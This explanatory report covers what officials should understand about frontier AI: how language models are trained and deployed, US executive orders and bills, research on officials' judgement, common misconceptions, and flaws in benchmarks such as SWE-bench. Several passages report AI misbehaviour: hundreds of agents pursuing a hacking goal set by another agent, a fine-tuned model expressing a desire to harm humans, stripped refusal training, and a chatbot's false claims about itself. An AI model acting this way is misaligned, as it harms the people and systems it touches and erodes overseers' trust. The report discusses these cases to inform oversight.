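# What Officials Need to Understand About Frontier AI, and Whether Training Teaches It

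## What frontier AI is and what officials decide about it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that counted as frontier two years ago may be ordinary now. People mostly use these models through products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A handful of companies build the models. Legislators, regulators, civil servants and judges decide what those companies may release, what they must disclose and who pays when something goes wrong. Very few of these officials have ever trained or studied a model.

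Officials probably do harm when they treat AI as a person, trust test scores too much or misjudge how fast the technology improves, though many other misunderstandings about AI are harmless. Governments and universities offer short courses to help, which raises the question of whether a few hours or days of teaching improves officials' decisions. Answering it requires a rough understanding of how the technology works, what officials decide about it, and how researchers could distinguish good decision-makers from those who are only confident.

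### From training text to working product

Most frontier models are large language models or were developed from them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) gives a simplified explanation of how these models work that a non-engineer can follow.

Developers begin with pretraining. They split an enormous body of text, and increasingly images and other material, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If that probability was 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69; if it was 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction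 that would reduce the penalty. It repeats this across the whole body of text. Lin describes the result as an approximation of how language continues in a given context, rather than a table of stored answers.

A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. In instruction tuning, they show it requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and the training program rewards the kind they prefer. Developers also reward models for solving mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. All of this training changes the same weights that hold what the model learned in pretraining, and Lin stresses that it does not add a removable safety filter to a neutral model. Two versions of one base model can behave quite differently after different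 tuning, so a safety test of one is weak evidence about the other.

To deploy the model, the developer freezes its weights and wraps it in a product with standing instructions, a user interface, input and output filters, and often tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The model still only produces probabilities for the next token. The product uses them to pick a token, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. If the resulting text requests a tool, the product runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. By repeating this loop a few hundred times, the system can search a database, write a program, test it and fix it. Lin notes that such a loop can work as a decision-making controller even though each step is next-token prediction, but distinguishes this competence at tasks from agency, which needs its own evidence.

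An AI product stores information in several places. The weights hold what the model learned in training, and they don't change while people use it. The context, the text the model receives for one exchange, works as short-term memory. The product may also keep notes or logs in a database outside the model, and the company may later use those logs to train a new model. An official who wants to know what happens to a citizen's data has to ask about each of these places separately.

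The developers of a frontier model find out what it can do by testing it, sometimes months after release, because nobody writes its abilities in line by line. In tax software, by contrast, a programmer writes a rule for each deduction, and an inspector can read the rule. One problem with tests (called benchmarks when they have a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule) is that their results depend on how the model is set up. A success shows that the system can do the task under those conditions, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave the model poor instructions or the wrong tools. Lin advises stating the product, the tools and the method of picking tokens whenever one describes what a system can do. The dependence on tools is awkward for regulators, because a company can change what its product does by connecting the same model to an email account, without any new training.

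### What the law calls it

United States federal law defines AI much more broadly, as roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives people have set. That definition covers both spam filters and the most capable models.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The new term covers all AI, including simple systems such as spam filters. The White House argued that today's systems far exceed what people had in mind when the older term came into use. But AI developers already used the word, typically for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal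 agencies*.

The order did not change the legal definition of AI. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, the law firm Wiley Rein (2026) told clients that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, and that the order does not widen or narrow what federal law covers. That could change, since Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Federal agencies use the terms inconsistently. Giella found both on the same State Department page and in the same Department of Energy announcement. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Officials cannot tell from the term "SI" in a federal document how capable a system is.

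### The officials and their decisions

An oversight decision is a decision about AI itself: a law, an approval, a threshold, an enforcement action or a ruling on AI evidence. Different officials face different kinds of oversight decisions.

Legislators and their staff decide whether to have a regulator and what powers it gets. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

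| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main control | Government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release | A licence: no release without approval | No binding federal safety standards |

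The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three, and it is the only one with a Republican backer. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues plainly want strong regulation, but they think the bill's biggest problem is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

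Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July to set a uniform national standard and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

Each of these designs depends on some technical belief, even if a legislator prefers it for non-technical reasons. A limit on the growth of capabilities makes sense only if someone can measure that growth, and a licence only if the people who grant it can tell a reassuring test from an uninformative one. Whether an 18-month delay is tolerable depends almost entirely on how much one expects models to improve in that time.

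Regulators and other executive-branch officials set thresholds, grant or refuse approvals, and follow up on companies' promises. The AI security order that Trump signed in June 2026 calls for a threshold decision. According to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide which new models count as frontier models. Officials at these agencies will have to choose the tasks and the passing score, and outsiders will have a hard time checking those choices.

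The White House accord is an example of the follow-up work. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it in September 2026, and on December 3 they agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model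 safety’*, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. It is easy to verify that a company has hired an auditor, but harder to assess the audit itself, and whoever reads it needs to ask which version of the model the auditor examined, with which tools attached, and who chose the tests.

Civil servants do much of this reading. They also draft the standards, write the briefings that ministers and members rely on, and buy AI systems for government. Judges decide whether to admit evidence that an AI system produced or analysed, how much weight to give it, and who is liable for harm. If the SAFE AI Act's liability rule became law, courts would have to decide what makes a model's action "unintended", and a judge who thinks of the model as an employee might decide differently from one who thinks of it as a faulty appliance.

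Overseeing AI is different from using it at work. A committee aide is using an office tool when asking a chatbot to summarise a bill, but is overseeing AI when judging whether a company's audit is good enough. Most AI training for officials is for office use, and covers how to write instructions for a chatbot, what not to paste into it and how to check its answers. Some of that helps with oversight, since anyone who has caught a chatbot inventing a citation has learned something about evidence. But daily use only shows a person how one product handles their own tasks. It teaches little about what the underlying model could do with other tools, or about how to read somebody else's test of it.

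### What good judgement means

Judgement here means the ability to tell strong evidence from weak and to decide accordingly. Researchers can measure it by looking at how accurate a person is, whether their confidence matches their accuracy, and how they respond to evidence of different quality.

Accuracy is how often someone is right about questions that have an answer, such as whether a given model can complete a given task. A standard measure that also takes confidence into account is the Brier score. It takes the probability a person gives to their answer, subtracts 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong, squares the result and averages over the questions. Lower is better. Suppose two members of a committee each answer ten questions and get six right, but one claims to be 90% sure every time and the other 60%. The first scores 0.33 and the second 0.24. The first member does worse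 than someone who admits to guessing and puts 50% on every answer, who would score 0.25, despite getting as many answers right as the second member. Researchers call a person well calibrated when, for example, about 60% of the things they believe with 60% confidence turn out to be true.

Calibration is not enough by itself, because a person can achieve it by saying 60% to everything, without distinguishing strong claims from weak ones. To test whether officials can tell them apart, a researcher might show some officials a claim about an AI system backed by an independent test, and show others the same claim backed only by the maker's press release. The researcher would then measure the difference between the two groups' belief in the claim. A course that makes people more suspicious of everything they hear about AI will lower belief in both groups but may leave the difference unchanged, and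 this change of attitude is easy to mistake for better judgement.

Such measures can cover only so much, because many oversight decisions depend on values, such as how much economic growth to give up for how much safety. Two people with excellent judgement can vote opposite ways on a licensing bill. If a course makes officials more or less keen on regulation, that does not in itself make them better or worse at assessing evidence.

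### How researchers study training

A randomised trial is the strongest design for finding out what a course does. Researchers randomly assign people to the course or to a comparison group, which may get a different course or a place on a waiting list. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference comes from either the course or chance, and statistics can estimate how large a difference chance alone is likely to produce. The design weakens if many people drop out. For example, if the busiest officials leave the course but equally busy officials stay in the comparison group, the groups are no longer alike.

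A before-and-after evaluation questions participants at the start and end of a course, usually with no comparison group. It is cheap, and most course organisers use it. Scores may rise because people learned something, or because they saw the same questions twice, followed the news in between, or wanted to be polite to the teacher. People who disliked the course also tend not to fill in the second form.

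A survey asks a group of people what they think or do, but a single survey cannot show what caused their answers. In a typical example, the European Judicial Training Network (EJTN) asked judicial training institutions across Europe 65 questions for its *State of Judicial Training in Europe* (2026), and 53 institutions replied. The replies are good evidence of what these institutions say they offer, but no evidence of what any judge learned. Finally, a case report is a close account of a single decision. It can show how a misunderstanding entered a ruling or a law, but not how often this happens.

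Researchers usually report trial results in standard deviations so that readers can compare tests with different scales. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 points and the course group averages 65 while the comparison group averages 60, the effect size is 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average course participant then scores higher than about 69% of the comparison group, compared with about 58% for an effect of 0.2. Small trials measure such differences imprecisely. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.4 in either direction, so a true effect of 0.2 would be hard to tell from none. What the test measured also matters a great deal, because an effect of 0.5 could be a gain in confidence or in judgement, and the number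 alone doesn't show which.

People who evaluate training often sort outcomes into four levels devised by the American researcher Donald Kirkpatrick, whose scheme the EJTN report puts first in its chapter on evaluation. Reaction is whether participants liked the course and found it useful. Learning is what they know or can do at the end of it. Behaviour is what they do differently back at work, and results are what changes for the organisation or the public. In a two-day course for legislative staff on how to read AI safety tests, a feedback form measures reaction. A test in which staff rate good and bad evaluations measures learning, which is the level where most measures of judgement belong. To measure behaviour, somebody would have to read the staff's memos three months later and check whether the staff asked which version of the model a company had tested. Results would mean better law,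 which is very hard to measure because a law has hundreds of authors and its effects may take years to appear.

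## Conceptual analysis of the common misunderstandings

A course can improve officials' decisions only if it corrects mistakes that affect those decisions. Philosophers and AI researchers have studied these mistakes mostly by argument. They take a common claim, such as "it's just autocomplete", and ask what is true in it and what doesn't follow from it. This can show that a belief is confused and what kind of bad decision it would support.

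### Six misconceptions

Lin wrote his simplified account of language models to diagnose six misconceptions about them. He calls these folk theories, informal explanations people use to decide how to treat a technology, and he thinks researchers hold them as well as the public. Several began as careful arguments. "Stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, who criticised the size of the models, the origins of their training data and the harm that human-sounding text can do. Their claim that models string words together without reference to meaning was only part of their argument. The phrase became a folk theory when people began to use it as a full account of the systems.

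Lin argues that each misconception contains some truth but blurs at least one of four distinctions. The first is between a model's training objective and the deployed system built around it. The second is between everything the model has learned to produce and a single sample of its output. The third is between the kinds of memory (weights, context and outside storage). The fourth is between competence at tasks and agency, which would involve beliefs and intentions.

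| Misconception | What is true in it | What it blurs | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's just autocomplete" | Pretraining teaches models to predict the next token | Training objective and deployed system | How does its behaviour change when it has tools? |
| "It gives the average of the internet" | Pretraining fits common patterns in the text | Learned distribution and single sample | What happens with other instructions and sampling settings? |
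| "It only repeats its training data" | Models sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Kinds of memory | Is this output actually a copy? |
| "It remembers everything about me", or "nothing" | Weights stay fixed during use, but products may store more | Kinds of memory | Where does this product store information, and how does it reuse it? |
| "Safety training is a removable filter" | Separate filters exist, and companies can sometimes remove them | Training and deployment | What changes if the fine-tuning goes but the filters stay? |
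| "It thinks like a human", or "it understands nothing" | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Competence and agency | Which tasks can it do reliably, and what agency is someone assuming? |

Lin answers the autocomplete claim with the example of GeneGPT, which connects a language model to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. It scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Results also depend on how people work with a system. In a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which Lin cites, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors who could not, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Everett and colleagues later used the same cases but had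 the doctor and the AI assess each one separately before the AI wrote a synthesis. Doctors working this way scored 82–85%, against 75% for those with conventional resources.

The idea of a removable filter is partly right for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. But the company also trained refusals into the weights, so the model still refuses when it is run outside the app. Independent groups then removed many of these refusals by further training, and the model kept its ability to reason. An official who licenses a model with open weights therefore can't assume that its safety training is permanent, or that removing it would change nothing else.

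The distinctions about deployed systems and agency probably matter more than the others for most oversight decisions. Whether a model's output is average or copied matters in copyright and publishing, but decisions about releasing a frontier model seldom depend on it.

### From a blurred distinction to a faulty rule

Lin applied his questions to the AI policies of scientific publishers. The American Psychological Association warns that "the organization which runs the generative AI will likely have access to" whatever a user enters. The warning is sensible for many consumer chatbots, but a peer reviewer who runs a downloaded model on her own computer doesn't send the manuscript to anyone. A colleague who pastes it into a free chatbot may be giving it to a company that keeps it and trains on it. A rule that forbids putting manuscripts into "generative AI" treats both the same way. It also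 doesn't address who stores the text, for how long and for what purpose, which the manuscript's author would most want to know. Lin's evidence here is the policy's wording, and he doesn't show that it misled any reviewer.

A regulator could make a similar mistake with higher stakes. Suppose a financial regulator has to approve AI models before banks use them with customers, and its staff write that an approval lasts until the bank replaces the model. The regulator tests and approves a bank's chatbot that explains mortgages. Six months later, the bank connects the same model to its payment system so that the chatbot can move customers' money. The approval still stands because the bank has not replaced the model, although the regulator has never tested the chatbot with access to payments.

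The staff confused the model with the product. If they had asked how the model's behaviour changes when it has tools, they would have tied the approval to the whole configuration: the model version, its standing instructions, tools, stored data and filters. They could then require a new test whenever the bank adds a tool that lets the system act. The drawback is that companies adjust their instructions constantly, so the regulator would have to decide which changes are big enough to require a new test. The US standards agency NIST comes close to this approach in its Generative AI Profile, which separates pretrained, adapted and deployed systems and calls for records of fine-tuning and for monitoring after release.

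Courts have also written rules that are too general. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers cited cases that a chatbot had invented. Lin points out that some US judges responded with orders about the use of AI in general, when the specific danger was fabricated sources.

### Errors in both directions

An official who thinks of a chatbot as a person may blame it instead of the company that made or deployed it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal rejected the suggestion that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own misinformation, and held the airline liable. If the tribunal had accepted it, companies would have had a reason to make promises to customers through chatbots to avoid liability.

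Anthropomorphism can also lead an official to trust a system's account of itself as they would a person's. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a Claude model running a vending machine business that told a customer it would deliver products "in person" and was wearing a navy blue blazer. Those claims are obviously false. A system's statement that it followed its safety instructions is easier to believe, but it comes from the same process and needs checking against logs.

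The deflationary view is the opposite mistake and may be just as common in politics. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* says the view is deeply embedded in left-wing debate, largely through Bender's influence. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* blames newspapers, saying they love to print that AI is a "word guessing program" because it sounds technically sophisticated. These impressions come from commentators who oppose the view, so they are weak evidence of how widespread it is.

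In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) warn that if everyone believed AI systems were just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see why they might threaten anyone. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that the goal came from another AI agent, not from a human. An official who was sure that such systems only guess words would have had little reason to ask in advance what hundreds of them could do with access to a network.

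Deflationists can support regulation. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the field's name was a marketing term from the start, and someone who agrees might well want strict rules on training data, bias and false advertising. A deflationist is likely to miss the hazards that arise because a system is good at something, such as breaking into computers. One can also reject the picture of AI as a person without belittling AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as something like a separate species, but they compare it to electricity and the internet.

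The same official can make both errors, for example by taking a chatbot's apology as sincere while assuming it could never find a flaw in a bank's software.

### Does predicting text rule out reasoning?

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the step from "it predicts the next token" to "it can't really reason" the Redescription Fallacy. A piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, but it doesn't follow that a piano can't produce harmony. Nor does it follow that brains can't reason because they consist of neurons firing. A low-level description can be true and still leave open what the whole system can do. To show that a language model can't reason, a critic needs evidence that this kind of system is incapable of it.

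Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) analyse the argument in more detail in *Deflating Deflationism*. Next-token prediction makes reasoning unnecessary as an explanation only if accepting one explanation means rejecting the other, and prediction is the better of the two. They doubt that the two explanations usually conflict. Completing the sentence "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a prediction task and a logic task, and a model may learn some logic to do it.

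They also doubt that token prediction is the better explanation, because it fits any output after the fact and so can't be used to forecast one. Suppose a model passes a test of whether it can track a story character's false beliefs. If the model has this ability in general, it should pass other tests of it, and a researcher can check whether it does. Knowing that the model predicts tokens gives the researcher no reason to expect it to pass or fail.

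Deflationists have a better argument when they point to failures. If a model solves a problem but fails once someone rewords it, it may lack the ability. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such failures are evidence but warn that they may have a narrow cause. Models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks instead of letters. People make odd mistakes too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's.

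The argument from training is much stronger against claims that models have feelings. Developers train models on a great deal of human writing about pain, so a model will produce sentences about pain whether or not it feels any. Grzankowski and colleagues think it plausible that this fully explains such sentences. Their position, which they call modest inflationism, allows talk of a model's beliefs and desires in a thin sense (internal states that represent something and play the right part in producing behaviour) but is cautious about consciousness. They concede that the thin account of belief may be wrong about human belief. The useful point for an official is that facts about training are a good reason to doubt a chatbot's report that it is suffering, but a poor reason to doubt the result of a test in which it broke into a network.

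### Whether to describe AI systems by their goals

The best-known philosophical case against using words like "knows" and "believes" for language models is Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). It compares Bob, who says that Burundi is south of Rwanda, with a simple chatbot that gives the same answer. Bob understands that someone has asked him a question, wants to inform them, and could look at a map if they doubted him. The model inside the chatbot computes which words are likely to follow the question. Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is a likely next word is different from knowing where Burundi is, just as knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" is not knowing any fact about the world. He holds that a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can update them using evidence from the world.

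Shanahan doesn't mind people saying that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, because they don't then expect the phone to behave like a person. Language models sound so human that people do expect this of them, and he thinks the harm comes from that expectation.

Shanahan's argument applies best to the simple chatbots of 2022. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he rejects the reading that these systems are "just" predictors which can never have beliefs, and adds that the word "belief" needs less caution as systems gain sight, tools and the ability to act. Many current products search the web, run programs and adjust their next steps based on the results. By his own standard, the objection to saying that such a system "believes" a file is missing is now weaker.

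The main reply to Shanahan's caution relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating something as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and goals to predict what it will do. Levine agrees that calculators shouldn't be described in terms of goals. But when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do, and the answer helps predict its next mistake. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) adds that people who demand "explainable" AI want intelligible reasons for what a system did, which are often easier to give in terms of goals than algorithms.

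Some evidence for this reply comes from experiments on training. When researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code in response to ordinary requests, it began to express a desire to harm humans. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, explain this by treating the AI assistant as a character that the model has learned to simulate. Someone who slips security flaws into other people's code is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code shifts the character towards malice. If the request openly asks for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and training on the same code does not produce the broad change. Knowing only that the model predicts tokens would not have led anyone to expect this difference.

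One reason to be careful with this account is that Marks and colleagues apply it largely to results that were already known, the same weakness Grzankowski and colleagues find in the next-token explanation. They do cite a result closer to a forecast, from Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining text produced better-behaved assistants. Mistakes unlike those people make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, look like counterevidence. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the model simulating its character badly, which may be right but makes the theory harder to refute. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains.

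Successful prediction also doesn't prove that the goals exist. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) warns that whether people attribute intentions depends on the context, and that researchers who probe for intentional behaviour will find some. A regulator who reads that a model "schemed" in a test should ask what the model did, how often, and whether another description would have predicted it equally well.

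One compromise is to describe a chatbot's conversation as role-play. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this, following Shanahan and colleagues, because it lets people discuss the character without crediting the system with an inner life. The recommendation leaves open whether artificial minds are possible. Officials could go a little further and accept any statement about a system's goals that yields a testable prediction. For example, they could accept "This agent will try to get around spending limits", because a tester can set a limit and see whether the agent tries to get around it. This test would not justify saying "The agent is to blame", because that is a claim about responsibility, which no amount of predictive success supports.

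### How a misunderstanding does harm

An official's false belief causes harm only if four conditions are met. First, the official holds the belief when making the decision. Second, the official would have decided differently without it. Third, no adviser, colleague or opposing lawyer corrects it in time. Fourth, the result is worse than it would otherwise have been.

In the bank example, the staff confused the model with the product. But they might have written the same rule even without that confusion, because repeated testing is expensive. An engineer might also have spotted the gap during the public consultation. Even with the rule in force, customers lose nothing unless the bank adds payments and the system then makes an error that a new test would have caught.

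The chance of harm is the product of the chances of passing each step, given that the belief has passed the earlier ones. Suppose, for illustration, that half of officials hold a misconception, one in five of their decisions depends on it, half of those decisions go uncorrected, and half of the uncorrected ones turn out worse. The chance of harm per decision is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or one in forty. But advisers may share the misconception and so fail to correct it. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms are common and increasing. They stress that technical experts anthropomorphise automatically too. If nine in ten errors went uncorrected instead of half, the chance of harm would rise to 0.045. This is a reason to teach staff as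 well as the officials they advise, since a well-informed aide can stop an error even if the minister still holds the misconception.

The size of the harm matters as well as its probability. A rare mistake about when to block a dangerous model could do far more harm than a common one about what chatbots remember.

Confused wording in a policy that hardly anyone follows, such as scientific journals' rules on AI, probably does little harm. He and Bu (2026), whose study Lin cites, found that roughly 70% of journals had adopted AI policies, most of which required authors to disclose their use of AI. Few authors disclosed it, AI-assisted writing kept increasing, and its rate did not differ detectably between journals with and without policies. The study measured only AI-assisted writing, so it can't rule out other harms, such as leaks of confidential manuscripts. Mistakes in the wording of a licensing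 law with real penalties would matter more, because the law would change what companies do.

Conceptual analysis can't supply the real figures for any of these steps. Lin's article has no data of its own, and he chose his policy examples to illustrate the misconceptions, so they don't show how many policies contain one. A confusion that philosophers find glaring might be rare in government, or common but nearly harmless. Researchers could find out how common it is by surveying a representative group of officials, but to measure its harm they would have to compare decisions made with and without it, which is much harder.

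## Research on what benchmark scores show

Researchers who study benchmarks have more evidence to work with than philosophers do, because they can check a test's questions and marking and compare the test with the claims people base on it. Their findings show how much trust a score deserves, but don't measure officials' actual trust in it.

### From tasks to a decision

GSM8K is a widely used benchmark of school math word problems. A program checks whether the model's final answer to each problem exactly matches the correct one. The score is the share of answers that match, so a model that gets 450 out of 500 right scores 90%. Other benchmarks award partial credit, or have people or another language model grade the answers. Some evaluators convert results into a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a stated chance of completing.

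An official seldom cares about those 500 problems in particular. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, use the theory of psychological testing to distinguish the inferences people make when they base a decision on a score. Each inference depends on assumptions that the score alone can't justify.

| Inference | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| From the test's tasks to similar tasks | The model did not learn from the test; the tasks are a random sample of their kind; there are enough of them |
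| From this test to other tests of the same ability | Results hold up when the tasks, data or scoring rule change |
| From tests to the ability itself | The tasks cover what matters in the ability, and the scoring rule rewards real success |
| From the ability to a decision | The rule for deciding weighs costs and benefits properly, treats groups fairly and has no harmful wider effects |

Suppose a company tells a regulator that its model refused 98% of the dangerous requests in a test. The regulator can conclude that the model would refuse 98% of such requests from the public only by assuming that the test's requests resemble the public's. Concluding that the model is safe also requires assuming that safety consists of refusing requests, but a model running an office's computers could delete files that nobody asked it to delete. Whether a 2% failure rate is acceptable depends on how much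 harm each failure could do.

Benchmark scores can support some conclusions and not others. ImageNet tests how well models recognise what is in a photograph. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers later rebuilt it with new photographs collected in the same way. Models scored about 11–14% worse on the new set, but their ranking stayed the same. Someone could therefore rely on ImageNet to choose between two models, but not to predict how often a model would make mistakes in a new setting.

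### Whether the tasks measure the ability

Construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, often goes unexamined. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 articles from leading AI conferences up to 2024. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed the 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark or substantially changed an existing one.

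About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is a typical example, and the dispute over its meaning makes it hard to write into law. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

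Without statistics, readers of a league table can mistake chance differences between models for real ones. If a model scores 80% on 500 randomly chosen tasks, the margin of error is about plus or minus 3.5 percentage points, so another model with 82% may be no better. Comparing the two models task by task would give a more precise estimate of the difference. But evaluators routinely discard the results for individual tasks once they have the total, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026).

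A benchmark can use difficult tasks and still not measure the intended skill. AIME is an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that people can work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark built from these questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they are less comfortable with treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning, because its problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

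The review's percentages are somewhat uncertain, because two people who reviewed the same 46 articles agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The review may also have missed important tests that AI companies released without peer review. In addition, an article may describe a good test without giving evidence that the test is valid.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, covers a wider range of problems. It reviews about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 and groups their criticisms under nine headings, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial pressure, gaming and saturation. Because the researchers looked for studies that criticise benchmarks, their review shows what can go wrong but not how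 often it does.

In one of their examples, a model seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays very accurately, but it was recognising the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. The model would probably have done worst on untreated collapsed lungs, which are the ones a hospital would want it to find.

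Safety tests can mislead in a similar way. Eriksson and colleagues cite work by Ren and colleagues, who found that scores on many popular safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. A company can then present a more capable model as a safer one, even if its biases and other hazards have not decreased.

### How a standard coding test lost its value

SWE-bench Verified was a carefully made test, but faulty grading and contamination made its scores unreliable. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real problem reports from 12 open-source projects written in the programming language Python. The model gets a report and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code to fix the problem. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. The model succeeds only if its code passes all of them.

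Some of these hidden tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500. Scores on this subset, called SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models.

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one case, the hidden tests required a function name that the problem report never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

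That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole test. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, so the leading models may already have been close to the highest score they could legitimately get.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can let a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't. OpenAI noticed that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the problem report didn't spell out, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used another model to prompt versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the test. All three reproduced specific details of some problems or their original fixes. Gemini did so when given only a problem's reference number.

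Faulty grading had lowered the scores and contamination had raised them, but nobody could say by how much. OpenAI stopped reporting the test in February 2026 and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. The finding is fairly believable because the company was criticising a test it had curated, and its own model was among the contaminated ones.

The recommendation lasted less than five months. Leading models' scores on the new test's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken. Many of the hidden tests were again too strict, but some let incomplete fixes pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an outsider's audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15–24% of the problems were unsolvable. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped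 the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

A rise from 75% to 81% was therefore poor evidence of how much the models had improved, though this doesn't mean they couldn't program.

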